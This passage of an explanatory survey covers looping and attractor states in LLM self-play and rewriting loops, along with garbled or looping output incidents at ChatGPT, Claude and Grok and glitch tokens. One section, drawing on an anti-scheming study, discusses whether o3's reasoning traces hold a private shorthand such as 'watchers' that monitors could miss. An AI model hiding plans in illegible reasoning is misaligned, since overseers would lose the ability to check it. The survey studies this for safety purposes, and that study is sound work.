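| Swapping words, 5% each round | 0.77 | 0.62 |

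Even the score of 0.67 means texts two rounds apart differed by only 0.33 on average, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase. Raising GPT-4o-mini's temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 made the texts differ more, but they still alternated, and higher temperatures produced nonsense. If the researchers kept choosing the most probable of ten candidates, this would have offset some of the added randomness.

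Switching among four models didn't end the alternation either. The other models' paraphrases even became easier for Llama-3-8B to predict as the rounds went on. The models therefore seem to share some tendencies in wording, perhaps because their training text was similar.

Wang and colleagues found the same two-step pattern in other tasks that a model can reverse, with scores of 0.86 for polishing a text and 0.83 for simplifying it. The scores for translating between English and Chinese (0.87) and for switching between formal and informal style (0.65) are less surprising, because the instruction itself alternates in those tasks and so builds in a period of two. Those scores do show, however, that each new text was close to the previous one in the same language or style.

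### When the instruction keeps the text moving

In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) compared two instructions while keeping everything else the same. In both loops, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started with a sentence about music connecting people and rewrote its own output 50 times at a temperature of 0.8. One instruction was to make the sentence slightly more natural while keeping exactly the same meaning, and the other was to summarize the text and then write an abstract negation of its main idea.

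Tacheny represented the meaning of each text as an embedding, so each loop traced a path through the embedding space. Tacheny then measured the similarity between any two points on the path, using a scale calibrated to human judgements.

| | Rewriting loop | Negation loop |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous text | 0.82 to 0.95 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the starting sentence | Settled near 0.75 | Mostly below 0.2 |
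| Stable clusters | One to five, depending on the threshold | None |

A cluster here is a run of consecutive texts in which each has a similarity of at least 0.8 to the one before, and all stay close to their common average. The method allows up to two lapses in a row. Tacheny calls a loop contractive if it eventually stays in one cluster, oscillatory if it moves among several recurring clusters, and exploratory if it never settles. The rewriting loop looked contractive, and the negation loop looked exploratory.

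The contractive rewriting loop and the alternating paraphrases can both hold. Embeddings measure meaning, so two alternating paraphrases of one idea would fall into a single cluster even when edit distance, which measures wording, shows them to be different. Tacheny also prompted for a small improvement, not for different words.

The definition of a cluster also misses some repeating loops. A loop that alternated between a claim and its opposite would never have two similar texts in a row, so it would contain no clusters and would count as exploratory, even though it repeated perfectly. Comparing texts two steps apart, as Wang and colleagues did, would reveal such a cycle. Tacheny's experiment shows that the instruction can change how a loop behaves, but it can't show how reliably, because it used only one starting sentence and ran each instruction once.

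### "Spiritual bliss" in Claude

In self-play, the model isn't told to rewrite anything, and the whole exchange stays in the context. Anthropic described such conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 in the section of its May 2025 system card on the model's possible welfare.

According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), more than 90 percent of the conversations between copies of a model went through the same three phases. The copies explored philosophical questions, then thanked each other, and finally exchanged symbols with hardly any words. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* gives a figure of about 100 percent for open-ended conversations.

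The state was less common when the model had something else to do. In automated tests that gave Claude specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful, Anthropic found that about 13 percent of interactions reached the state within 50 turns. A passage from the card that appears in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* also describes conversations in which the copies discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude as usual, but typically ended the exchange naturally before any spiritual phase or silence.

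Later Claude models behave differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April 2026, covers a similar test. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an independent summary of the results, lists seven Claude models with 200 conversations each, all 30 turns long. The openings were different wordings of an instruction to act freely. For five of the models, the commonest topics were:

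| Model | Commonest topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | About 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | About 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | About 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | About 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

*Section 7*, another page of the same summary, reports that 55 percent of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent loops about the conversation itself rather than in emoji or bliss.

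Opus 4's 35 percent probably differs from the earlier figure of over 90 percent because the two measure different things, since a conversation can pass through philosophy and gratitude without having consciousness as its main topic. The openings may also have differed. Either way, spiritual bliss can't be the natural endpoint of every model that talks to itself, because the typical subject changed between models from the same company.

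### Different models, different endings

A self-play experiment in February 2026 covered models from many developers. Each model talked to a copy of itself for 30 turns, starting from each of five openings, such as "You have complete freedom to discuss whatever you want." The system prompt, which sets a model's general role, described it as a helpful assistant. Several models had a recognisable way of ending:

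| Model | Typical course of the conversation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Designs systems and procedures, then refines them through numbered versions |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Escalates into invented words and pseudo-scientific word salad |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Examines its own honesty, says goodbye, then sends empty messages |
| OLMo 3.1 Instruct and OLMo 3 Think | No single pattern, but some endless farewells |

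Someone later ran about 30 similar conversations with GPT-4o, and most ended in bullet points about some technology. In the Claude transcripts, the copies seemed to know from the start that they were talking to another AI, so they may have received a different system prompt from the other models, which would make the comparison less reliable.

All five openings also had a similar tone, inviting the model to explore freely, which may encourage talk about consciousness or silence. There is some evidence from GPT-5.2 that the ending doesn't depend only on this tone. When the opening asked for a conversation about climbing, the copies went from climbing styles to what climbing grades mean, and finally sent each other the same short lines about grades being local.

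One system prompt told GPT-5.2 not to design frameworks, number its versions or write structured documents, which delayed this behaviour but did not prevent it. The copies began with a natural discussion of why busy days can feel alike, but by turn 22 they were building a step-by-step decision procedure. When the researcher combined the ban with the climbing topic, the model stayed out of its usual pattern for at least 30 turns. The conversation remained on climbing in all three runs, although it became extremely technical.

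Conversations between different models could also become repetitive. In one, Grok and Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented a colour, wrote a covenant to honour it and performed a ritual. Sonnet then wrote that they seemed to be locked in a pattern and proposed stopping, but the exchange still ended with both models sending identical one-line messages about the colour being at rest.

### How the endings change during training

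OLMo's developers publish copies of the model from different stages of training, so the February experiment could track how its self-play changed over training. The stages are supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning.

| Stage of training | What the copies wrote |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, step 1,000 | Lists of an assistant's duties with ever longer chains of postscripts |
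| Fine-tuning, step 6,000 | Verbatim loops in all five runs |
| Training on pairs of answers | Varied content, including programming tutorials and a fantasy story |
| Reinforcement learning, steps 50 and 500 | Detailed talk about physics, gene editing and bioluminescent squid |
| Reinforcement learning, step 2,300 | Short meditative lines in four of five runs |
| Released model | Short meditative lines in two of five runs |

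The verbatim loops at step 6,000 repeat every two messages, one from each copy. In the published example, both copies send exactly the same paragraph, which offers help with learning, creative ideas and solving problems. The Instruct version of OLMo behaved similarly after its own fine-tuning. Its copies got stuck thanking each other and offering assistance between turns 2 and 11.

These loops resemble verbatim loops within a single text, but they have an additional cause. Fine-tuning teaches a model to answer messages with an offer of help, so it answers an offer of help with another one. Training on pairs of better and worse answers largely removed this behaviour in the Instruct version, perhaps because the better answers contained more substance.

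It is less certain that meditative endings became more common during reinforcement learning. With only five runs per stage, a difference between two and four such endings could be due to chance, and the released model had fewer of them than the step-2,300 version.

A reader of the results computed a compression ratio for each file of conversations as a rough measure of repetition. The ratio was 57 for Trinity Large, an open model from Arcee AI. It was mostly between about 15 and 57 for OLMo's fine-tuning checkpoints, and about 9 to 12 for recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Files in which two different models talked to each other had ratios of 3 to 4.

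Each compression ratio describes a whole file, so the ratios don't establish that mixing models prevents repetition. A file with several conversations, or one that stores each message more than once, compresses better whatever the models wrote. One Llama file had a ratio of 1.2, probably because it was almost empty. Comparing single conversations of equal length would remove this problem.

### Debates in a space of meanings

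Ko and Geiping took measurements rather than relying on impressions of transcripts. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, such as zoos, the death penalty and the four-day working week, for 20 turns each. One model supported a position and the other opposed it. The two were copies of the same model in self-play and different models in mixed play.

The abstract mentions seven models, the ones in the analysis of mixed debates. The methods section lists ten. The main self-play results cover eight, including Claude Opus 4.5, whose conversations lasted only ten turns because of the cost.

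Each response became an embedding of 384 numbers. Two responses about zoos would be similar simply because both mention animals, so Ko and Geiping subtracted the average embedding of all responses on the same topic:

xᵢ = eᵢ − average of e over all responses on that topic

The remainder reflects how a response differs from others on its topic, such as in style or emphasis. The conversation's endpoint is the embedding of its final response. If a model has an attractor, its endpoints for different topics should lie close together and away from other models' endpoints.

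Ko and Geiping's basin separation score compares these distances. For model A, with endpoints a, and any other model B, with endpoints b, it is

S(A) = smallest value over all B of [average ‖a − b‖²] / W(A)

Here W(A) is the average squared distance of A's endpoints from their own centre. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat values above 1 as a sign that a model's endpoints are separate from those of the nearest other model.

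However, the score is above 1 by construction. If D is the distance between the two centres, the average squared distance between endpoints of A and B is always D² + W(A) + W(B), so

S(A) = 1 + (D² + W(B)) / W(A)

The added term can't be negative. Two models whose endpoints had the same centre and the same spread would score 2, although nothing separated them. A fairer baseline is the score each model would get if its centre coincided with that of its nearest rival. The published spreads make this easy to calculate:

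| Model | Published score | Score if the centres coincided |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 2.99 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 1.52 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 1.50 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 1.13 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.19 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.23 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.19 |

Every published score exceeds its baseline, so the models' centres differ, and by more than chance would explain. With 20 endpoints per model, random variation would produce a squared distance between centres of roughly (W(A) + W(B))/20, and the actual squared distances are at least five times as large. The models therefore finish their debates in different places on average, but each model's endpoints are widely spread. Nemotron's centre is about 0.34 from the nearest other model's centre, while its own endpoints typically lie 0.61 from their centre.

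On a scale from −1 to 1, a separate check of how well the endpoints group together gave 0.066 for grouping by model and −0.032 for grouping by topic, so even the grouping by model is weak. The lack of grouping by topic is not very informative, because subtracting each topic's average removes most of the difference between topics.

An attractor should also draw different starting points together, but the spread across topics shrank for only three of the eight models. From the first turn to the last, it fell by about 40 percent for Gemini Flash, 37 percent for GPT-4o mini and 13 percent for Qwen 3.5. It grew for the other five, by 31 percent for GPT-4.1 nano and by more than 150 percent for Claude Opus. The common opening may have made the first responses unusually similar, which would explain some of the growth, but growth still isn't evidence of convergence.

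Ko and Geiping's controls support the claim that the endpoints depend on the model. When both copies received the neutral role of discussant, the models still moved into different regions, so the debate roles don't create the differences. Selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended in similar regions. A different embedding model also gave broadly the same geometry.

### Which model changes the other?

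In mixed debates, the distance between the two models' endpoints was on average 23.6 percent smaller than the distance between their self-play endpoints on the same topic. It was 68 percent smaller for the pair GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and slightly larger for Grok and Gemini Flash. Part of the average reduction arises because the two endpoints of a mixed debate come from one conversation and tend to deal with the same points, whereas the self-play endpoints come from two separate conversations.

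To see who moved, Ko and Geiping drew a line from model A's self-play endpoint s_A to its partner's, s_B. They then measured how far along it A's endpoint in the mixed debate, m, had moved:

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

A value of 0 means no movement towards the partner, and a value of 1 means moving the whole way. The averages ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano.

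Random variation pushes these numbers up. Suppose the partner has no influence, and A's second debate ends at another random point around its usual position. With 384 dimensions, A's self-play endpoint almost always lies some distance from that usual position, and moving from there towards the partner also means moving partly back towards the usual position. The new endpoint will therefore seem to have moved towards the partner. A positive α is thus weak evidence of influence, but differences between models can still be informative.

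The difference between the two partners' values shows which model influenced the other more. Claude Haiku's lead was 0.54 over Nemotron, 0.51 over GPT-4o mini, 0.48 over Gemini Flash and 0.26 over Grok. Its lead over Qwen was only 0.04, which is within the margin of error. The evidence that GPT-4.1 nano is especially easy to influence is much more limited, because GPT-4o mini was its only partner in the published pairs.

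Haiku's influence on its partners also showed in the text. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, rated every turn for traits such as agreement, flattery and comments on the conversation itself. Haiku commented on the conversation far more than the other models did, and its partners did so more when they debated Haiku than when they debated their own copies. The movement in the embedding space is therefore more likely to reflect a real change in behaviour.

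### Are 20 or 30 turns enough to find an attractor?

Of these patterns, the paraphrase cycles best deserve to be called attractors. Wang and colleagues started from more than a thousand texts, saw about seven full cycles in each run, and found that the alternation continued despite edits in every round. They did not run the more direct test of making a single large edit and checking whether the old pair of sentences returned.

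Fifty steps can be too few to show whether a rewriting loop has reached its final state. At a medium threshold, Tacheny's loop had one cluster from the start to step 18 and another from step 21 to step 50. Anyone who had stopped at step 18 would have taken the first cluster for the final state, and a third could have formed after step 50.

A further problem with conversations is that their context grows with every message. OLMo's verbatim loops are still reasonable evidence of an attractor, because the copies start repeating themselves by turn 11 at the latest and continue for at least 19 more turns. For Claude's silence and GPT-5.2's systems, the evidence is mainly that several conversations ended alike. "Attractor" is a plausible description of these endings, but the experiments didn't test whether a settled conversation returns to the same pattern after being disturbed.

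Ko and Geiping's debates provide evidence that models tend to reach certain regions by turn 20. A conversation that was still drifting steadily in one direction would also have a typical position at turn 20. Running the debates for 200 turns and checking whether the positions at turns 20 and 200 agree could show whether the conversations had settled or were still drifting. Ko and Geiping cautiously call the regions "attractor-like", which fits the data better than their paper's title does.

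Clusters in a set of embeddings aren't enough to establish an attractor either. In *Mapping LLM attractor states*, Bricknell (2026) fed 1,000 long conversations from a public dataset to DeepSeek V3 and asked the model at the end of each what felt most alive in the conversation. The answers fell into five clusters, and a simple classifier could predict the cluster from the conversation moderately well. But each conversation produced only one answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model would have stayed in its cluster. A commenter also pointed out that the unusual question may have created the clusters, and suggested repeating the test with a very different question.

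### Why conversations might end up there

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposes an explanation based on small biases. He compares Claude's conversations to an image generator that repeatedly copies its own pictures until they turn into caricatures. If each reply strengthens a trait by 10 percent, the trait is about 17 times as strong after 30 turns. A bias too small to notice in an ordinary answer could therefore dominate a long conversation. If each reply instead weakens the trait by 10 percent, only about 4 percent of it remains after 30 turns.

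Ko and Geiping's debates partly fit this idea. Between the first and last three turns, average ratings rose from 0.28 to 0.69 for agreement and from 0.16 to 0.48 for positive sentiment, even though the models were told to disagree. But opinions didn't grow steadily more extreme. When the copies had no side to defend, their questionnaire answers settled at levels that differed between models. Amplification may apply more to tone than to opinions, or it may stop once a trait reaches a certain strength.

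Another proposal is that a long conversation with a copy is so unlike the fine-tuning data that the model reverts to base-model habits such as repetition. OLMo's early fine-tuning checkpoints were more repetitive, which seems to support this. However, the loops at step 6,000 consisted of polite offers of help, which the model presumably learned from fine-tuning. The meditative style was also prominent late in reinforcement learning, when the model was furthest from its base version. A direct test would be to give the base model the same openings and compare its endings with the finished model's.

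A related idea is persona drift, in which a model departs from the assistant character that developers trained it to play. According to Ko and Geiping, Li, Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that Llama-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself. Ko and Geiping also cite *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which identified a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how closely the model keeps to the assistant role. Models moved along this direction in long conversations, especially those that reflected on the model itself or involved vulnerable users.

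In the February experiment, having one copy play a human user changed the subject of the conversations but not their general course. Two copies of Grok began with a spreadsheet problem and ended up shouting about fantasy football, video games and beer. Two copies of Claude drifted into affectionate farewells and single emoji. The lack of a human partner could still be a cause of the drift, because the copy playing the user was a model with the same habits. A person might have kept the conversation on track. Measuring the assistant direction during self-play would show whether the model leaves its usual character before these endings appear, or whether some of them are part of that character.

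The format of the experiments may explain the farewells. People can stop talking when they have nothing left to say, but the models have to keep replying until the 30 turns are over, and a polite reply to a goodbye is another goodbye. In one exchange, after several empty messages, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that even their silence had become a loop.

The endings may not reveal what the models prefer to talk about, although some readers think they do because no user is steering the conversation. GPT-5.2's return to designing procedures despite a ban could reflect a preference, but a strong habit would explain it equally well. Claude's descriptions of its state as joyful are weak evidence of a preference because they could be part of the same pattern of text. Claude Opus 4 also brought some conversations to a natural end without reaching bliss. This weighs against the idea that it was aiming for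 bliss, since we would then expect the copies to reach it before they stopped.

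## Garbled and looping output in deployed systems

Researchers who run self-play experiments know which weights and settings they are using and can repeat a run, but a person who gets a strange answer from a commercial chatbot usually has only the text. The public therefore learns about product failures mostly from case reports, whose value depends on how much the company explained afterwards.

### ChatGPT, February 2024

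On the night of February 20, 2024, users began posting ChatGPT replies that mixed English, Spanish and gibberish, with a few emojis. Gizmodo reported that ChatGPT sometimes repeated one phrase until it filled the screen. ITPro's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why* reported that the problem seemed to affect GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model.

OpenAI's status page *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) shows that the company identified the issue seven minutes after announcing an investigation. ChatGPT was operating normally about seven and a half hours later. An optimization that OpenAI had released that day introduced a bug in the token-choosing step, where code for graphics processors returned incorrect results in certain configurations.

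OpenAI's phrase for the result, "slightly wrong numbers", is hard to interpret because token numbers are only labels, and consecutive numbers can belong to unrelated words. In *Can someone explain to me what went wrong with ChatGPT*, a reader of the forum LessWrong asked whether the system had picked the wrong tokens or had displayed the right ones as the wrong words.

If only the display was wrong, the context still held the correct tokens and the model continued with a sensible answer that nobody could read, whereas if the wrong tokens entered the context, the model had to continue from them. OpenAI's wording favours the second explanation. So does the "mind-ocean jello type" sample, which has some grammar, as if the model were continuing from words it would not normally produce.

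OpenAI didn't explain the repeated phrases. The bug may have put a phrase into the context a few times, and self-reinforcement would then have kept it repeating even on a server that was working correctly. Some users may also have run into an ordinary loop on a day when people were looking for faults.

### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic found three separate faults behind the complaints about Claude, and they overlapped in time.

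| Fault | Models | Start and end | Published share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers configured for contexts of a million tokens | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to mid-September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Servers gave high probability to tokens that should be rare | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | None |
| The search for the most probable tokens returned wrong results | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August to September 12 | None |

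The second fault produced the Thai greeting in English answers. The third has the best-documented mechanism. Claude's next-token probabilities were 16-bit numbers, but on Google's TPU chips the compiler, which translates the program for the hardware, converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Because of rounding differences, two operations that should have identified the same token as most probable could then give different results, and that token was sometimes missing from the list of candidates.

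In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token occasionally disappeared at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding another bug, in the approximate method the servers used to find the most probable tokens quickly. This method was supposed to risk errors only among the least likely candidates, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

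A sampler that drops the top token can do a lot of damage even when every logit is correct. Suppose the best token has a probability of 0.95 and the runner-up 0.01. If the sampler drops the best token and rescales the rest, each remaining token becomes 20 times as likely, and the runner-up rises to 0.2.

Anthropic took weeks to work this out. Its evaluations didn't detect the degradation users described, privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Complaints jumped on August 29 after a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, but nobody connected the two at first.

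Anthropic couldn't reproduce the third fault on Sonnet 4, so nobody knows whether that model had it, but the company reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic also didn't explain why a server configured for very long contexts gives worse answers to short requests.

### Grok, August 2026

TechCrunch reported on August 20, 2026 that xAI's chatbot Grok was sending users gibberish. One user asked for a PDF and received several paragraphs starting "match it without and your they and two for planets". Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* describes another user who found that the source links in an answer led to websites about reinforcement learning research. TechCrunch couldn't reproduce the problem.

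The complaints concerned Grok Lite, and The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) found no similar reports about Grok on X. The Italian news site TecnoAndroid's *Grok impazzisce sul web* adds that the mobile apps seemed unaffected and that reports had died out by Friday, August 21. This could equally point to a faulty group of servers, a bad setting, or a problem with whichever model Grok Lite uses.

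The only explanation came from the Grok account on X, where the chatbot writes the posts. It called the word salad a "rare temporary generation glitch", noted that xAI's status page showed no incidents, and advised starting a fresh chat. Some users still got gibberish after refreshing the page. A language model can write a plausible explanation without access to server logs, so the reply isn't evidence about the cause.

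The American Bazaar nevertheless printed the reply as a company statement. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), then recorded that xAI had acknowledged a temporary bug and that the bug was resolved. According to TecnoAndroid, xAI published no technical details.

The samples consist almost entirely of common English words. Tokens drawn evenly from a large vocabulary would include many word fragments, bits of code and foreign scripts, so token selection was still weighted toward common English words. A high temperature combined with top-k sampling could produce this pattern, as could a fault that cut the model off from its context.

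It is also unclear how the replies began. TecnoAndroid describes a sensible opening followed by a collapse, which would fit errors accumulating in the context. But the PDF reply was nonsense from its first word, before the context contained any of the model's own output. Both patterns may have occurred, or some users may have described their replies imprecisely.

### Glitch tokens

Models can produce strange output even when the servers are working properly. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that GPT-3 couldn't repeat certain strings. When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username, it answered "distribute".

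Glitch tokens are vocabulary entries that rarely appear in a model's training data. They can arise when developers build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. A username that appears on thousands of lines in the first collection gets its own token. If that username rarely appears in the second, training hardly adjusts the token's embedding, and the model receives a vector it never learned to process. *GlitchProber* (2024) found that such tokens trigger abnormal attention patterns and activity inside the network.

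*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 among the models still affected. In the paper's example, a model asked about "fort awesome" correctly describes a library of icons, but when asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token, it describes a game about building forts. The wrong answer is fluent, so a user who saw only that answer would have no reason to suspect the tokenizer.

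Estimates of how many glitch tokens exist depend heavily on the definition. Li et al. (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, analysed 7,895 of them from ten models. Tang and colleagues count 22,026 in Llama-3.1-8B alone, or 17 percent of its vocabulary, and 29,451 in Qwen3.8-27B, or 12 percent. They count a token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or give its length in characters. Language models are often bad at counting letters, so many of these tokens probably cause no trouble in ordinary use.

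Because the trouble lies in a single token, splitting the same text into different tokens can avoid it. The obvious way is to delete the rule that joins the pieces into the glitch token. In Tang and colleagues' tests, this repaired 37 percent of the glitch tokens in Llama and 41 percent in Qwen, but it also caused 10 percent of the normal tokens in Llama and 6 percent in Qwen to fail. For example, "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen, but the tokenizer needs it to build the normal token "Infrastructure".

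Their own method leaves the rules unchanged and replaces only the glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same string. Across ten open models, it repaired 85 percent of glitch tokens on average and caused no normal tokens to fail. Because the replacement doesn't change the model's weights, it can also help diagnose the problem. If an answer becomes sensible when the same string is split into different tokens, a glitch token is the likely cause.

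### Gemini's self-reproach

In the summer of 2025, users of Google's Gemini posted transcripts in which the model failed at a programming task and began to insult itself. In the best-known one, it called itself a disgrace to its profession and its family, then wrote "I am a disgrace" more than 80 times. Logan Kilpatrick of Google called this an "annoying infinite looping bug".

"Bug" could mean a server fault or a flaw in the trained model, but a server fault isn't needed to explain the transcripts. When a model works on a program for a long time, all its failed attempts and apologies stay in its context. Each apology makes another more likely, and once a sentence has appeared a few times, self-reinforcement can turn it into a verbatim loop. Programmers also often mock themselves online, so the model had material to imitate. This explanation doesn't assume that Gemini was distressed, though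 nobody outside Google could check it against the model's logits.

### Strange words in reasoning traces

Reinforcement learning can leave odd language in a model's chain of thought. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025, describes this in OpenAI's o3. The model's private reasoning contained words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions", "marinade" and "watchers" where they made little ordinary sense, sometimes several times in a row. The answers users saw were in normal English.

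Researchers disagree about whether such words mean anything. "Watchers" often reads like a name for whoever is checking the model's work, so some of the vocabulary could be a private shorthand. The training would allow a shorthand to develop, because it rewards the result and puts little pressure on the reasoning to be readable. But the same training could produce meaningless habits. If a stray word appears in successful attempts, reinforcement learning makes it more likely, whether or not it helped.

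In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose tested whether the illegible parts of a model's reasoning help it answer by making it use only the legible parts. Accuracy fell by 53 percent, which suggests that the illegible parts help, although cutting text out of the reasoning could hurt accuracy for other reasons. When Jose sampled many chains of thought for the same question, the less legible ones were neither better nor worse on average. The question matters for safety because people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning could miss a plan written in words they take for noise.

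### Scoring the output with a sound copy of the model

A serving fault can be told apart from the model's own behaviour by giving the suspicious text to a correctly running copy of the same model and recording how probable it finds each token. The result is the text's average surprise, here in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. One nat equals about 1.44 bits. The probabilities in this table are illustrative, not measurements from any incident:

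| Text | Typical probability of each token | Surprise in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim loop | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Readable answer | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Random tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 | 1/150,000 | 11.9 |

A loop scores near zero because the sound copy would have continued it too. The last figure, ln 150,000, is a minimum. It applies if the copy has come to assign every token the same probability. If the copy still assigns more probability to sensible text, most random tokens get far less than 1/150,000, and the average is higher.

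High surprise alone doesn't prove that a server was faulty, because a sound server at a high temperature also produces text that the model finds improbable. In the imaginary vocabulary with one sensible token and 49,999 senseless ones, a sound server at T = 2 picks a senseless token 96.5 percent of the time. Suppose an investigator has a long text with exactly that share of senseless tokens and scores it in two ways:

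| Temperature used for scoring | Surprise expected from a sound server | Surprise of the garbled text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 10.6 |

The same text would mean that something was badly broken if the server was set to T = 1, but that it was working correctly if it was set to T = 2, so the investigator has to know the sampling settings and apply them before scoring the text. A wrong setting can itself be the fault, for instance if someone changes a default by mistake. The remedy would then be to correct the setting, with no need to look for faulty hardware.

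The sampling settings also allow a stricter test. Under top-p sampling, a working sampler never chooses a token outside the set it keeps, so a single token from far outside that set is strong evidence of a fault. At temperature zero, a working sampler always picks the most likely token, except in near-ties that rounding could decide either way.

Averaging surprise over a whole answer can hide this kind of evidence. If the Thai greeting were one token with a probability of 10⁻⁸, its surprise would be 18.4 nats, but it would raise the average of a 1,000-token answer by only 0.018 nats. Scores for individual tokens would show the spike and could also show how a loop began. An almost impossible token followed by hundreds of tokens with near-zero surprise would mean that a fault had pushed the model into a loop, which the model then continued by itself.

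The copy must have the same weights as the model that wrote the text. A different model would probably assign low probability to "disclaim" and "marinade" in o3's reasoning, while o3 might assign them quite high probability. An answer about building forts should also score as normal under the model that misread "fortawesome". Both are behaviours of the trained model, so restarting a server would not fix them.

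### Running the same request on other hardware

Because of rounding differences, two machines that work correctly may generate different answers to the same prompt. Giving both machines the recorded text and comparing their logits at each position is more reliable than comparing their answers. If the original machine's logits are far off, the fault is in the network's calculations. If the two machines' logits agree but the recorded tokens are impossible under the sampling settings, the fault is more likely in the sampler.

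Anthropic's engineers made a similar comparison with a small piece of code. The approximate search that failed on TPUs gave correct results on ordinary processors, which placed the fault in how the code was translated for TPUs. Comparing platforms also helped, though more for some faults than others. The corrupted tokens never appeared on other companies' platforms, but misrouting did, peaking at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service.

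A clean result on a second attempt is weak evidence about what caused the first failure. The bug in the approximate search appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were enabled. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time. TechCrunch's failure to reproduce the Grok replies is therefore compatible with almost any cause, including a fault that xAI had already fixed.

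Outsiders can't run these tests on a closed model because they don't have the weights or the server's records. Even the companies that published post-mortems did not include such scores. Anthropic said that it had since developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and that it would run them continuously on its live systems.

### Rates and missing causes

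Posts on social media don't show how many answers were normal. If a service sends 100 million replies a day and one in 10,000 is garbled, 10,000 people could post a screenshot, while nearly everyone else would notice nothing. People also post the most striking cases. In early August 2025, Anthropic could not tell the first complaints about Claude from the usual variation in feedback, so a mild fault may never be recognized as an incident.

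A published rate of affected requests can understate the share of users affected. The misrouting affected between 0.8 and 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, but about 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message go to the wrong server. If requests were independent, a user would have a 30 percent chance of at least one misrouted request after 45 requests at the 0.8 percent rate. But a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people got many bad answers and most got none.

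OpenAI published no such figure for 2024, and xAI published none for 2026. Incident databases can't supply one, because their entries usually come from the same press reports. Their counts also mix failures with different causes, such as a broken sampler and a model that loops on a working server. Only xAI could settle the matter for Grok, and only if it kept the garbled replies along with the settings and model version that produced them.
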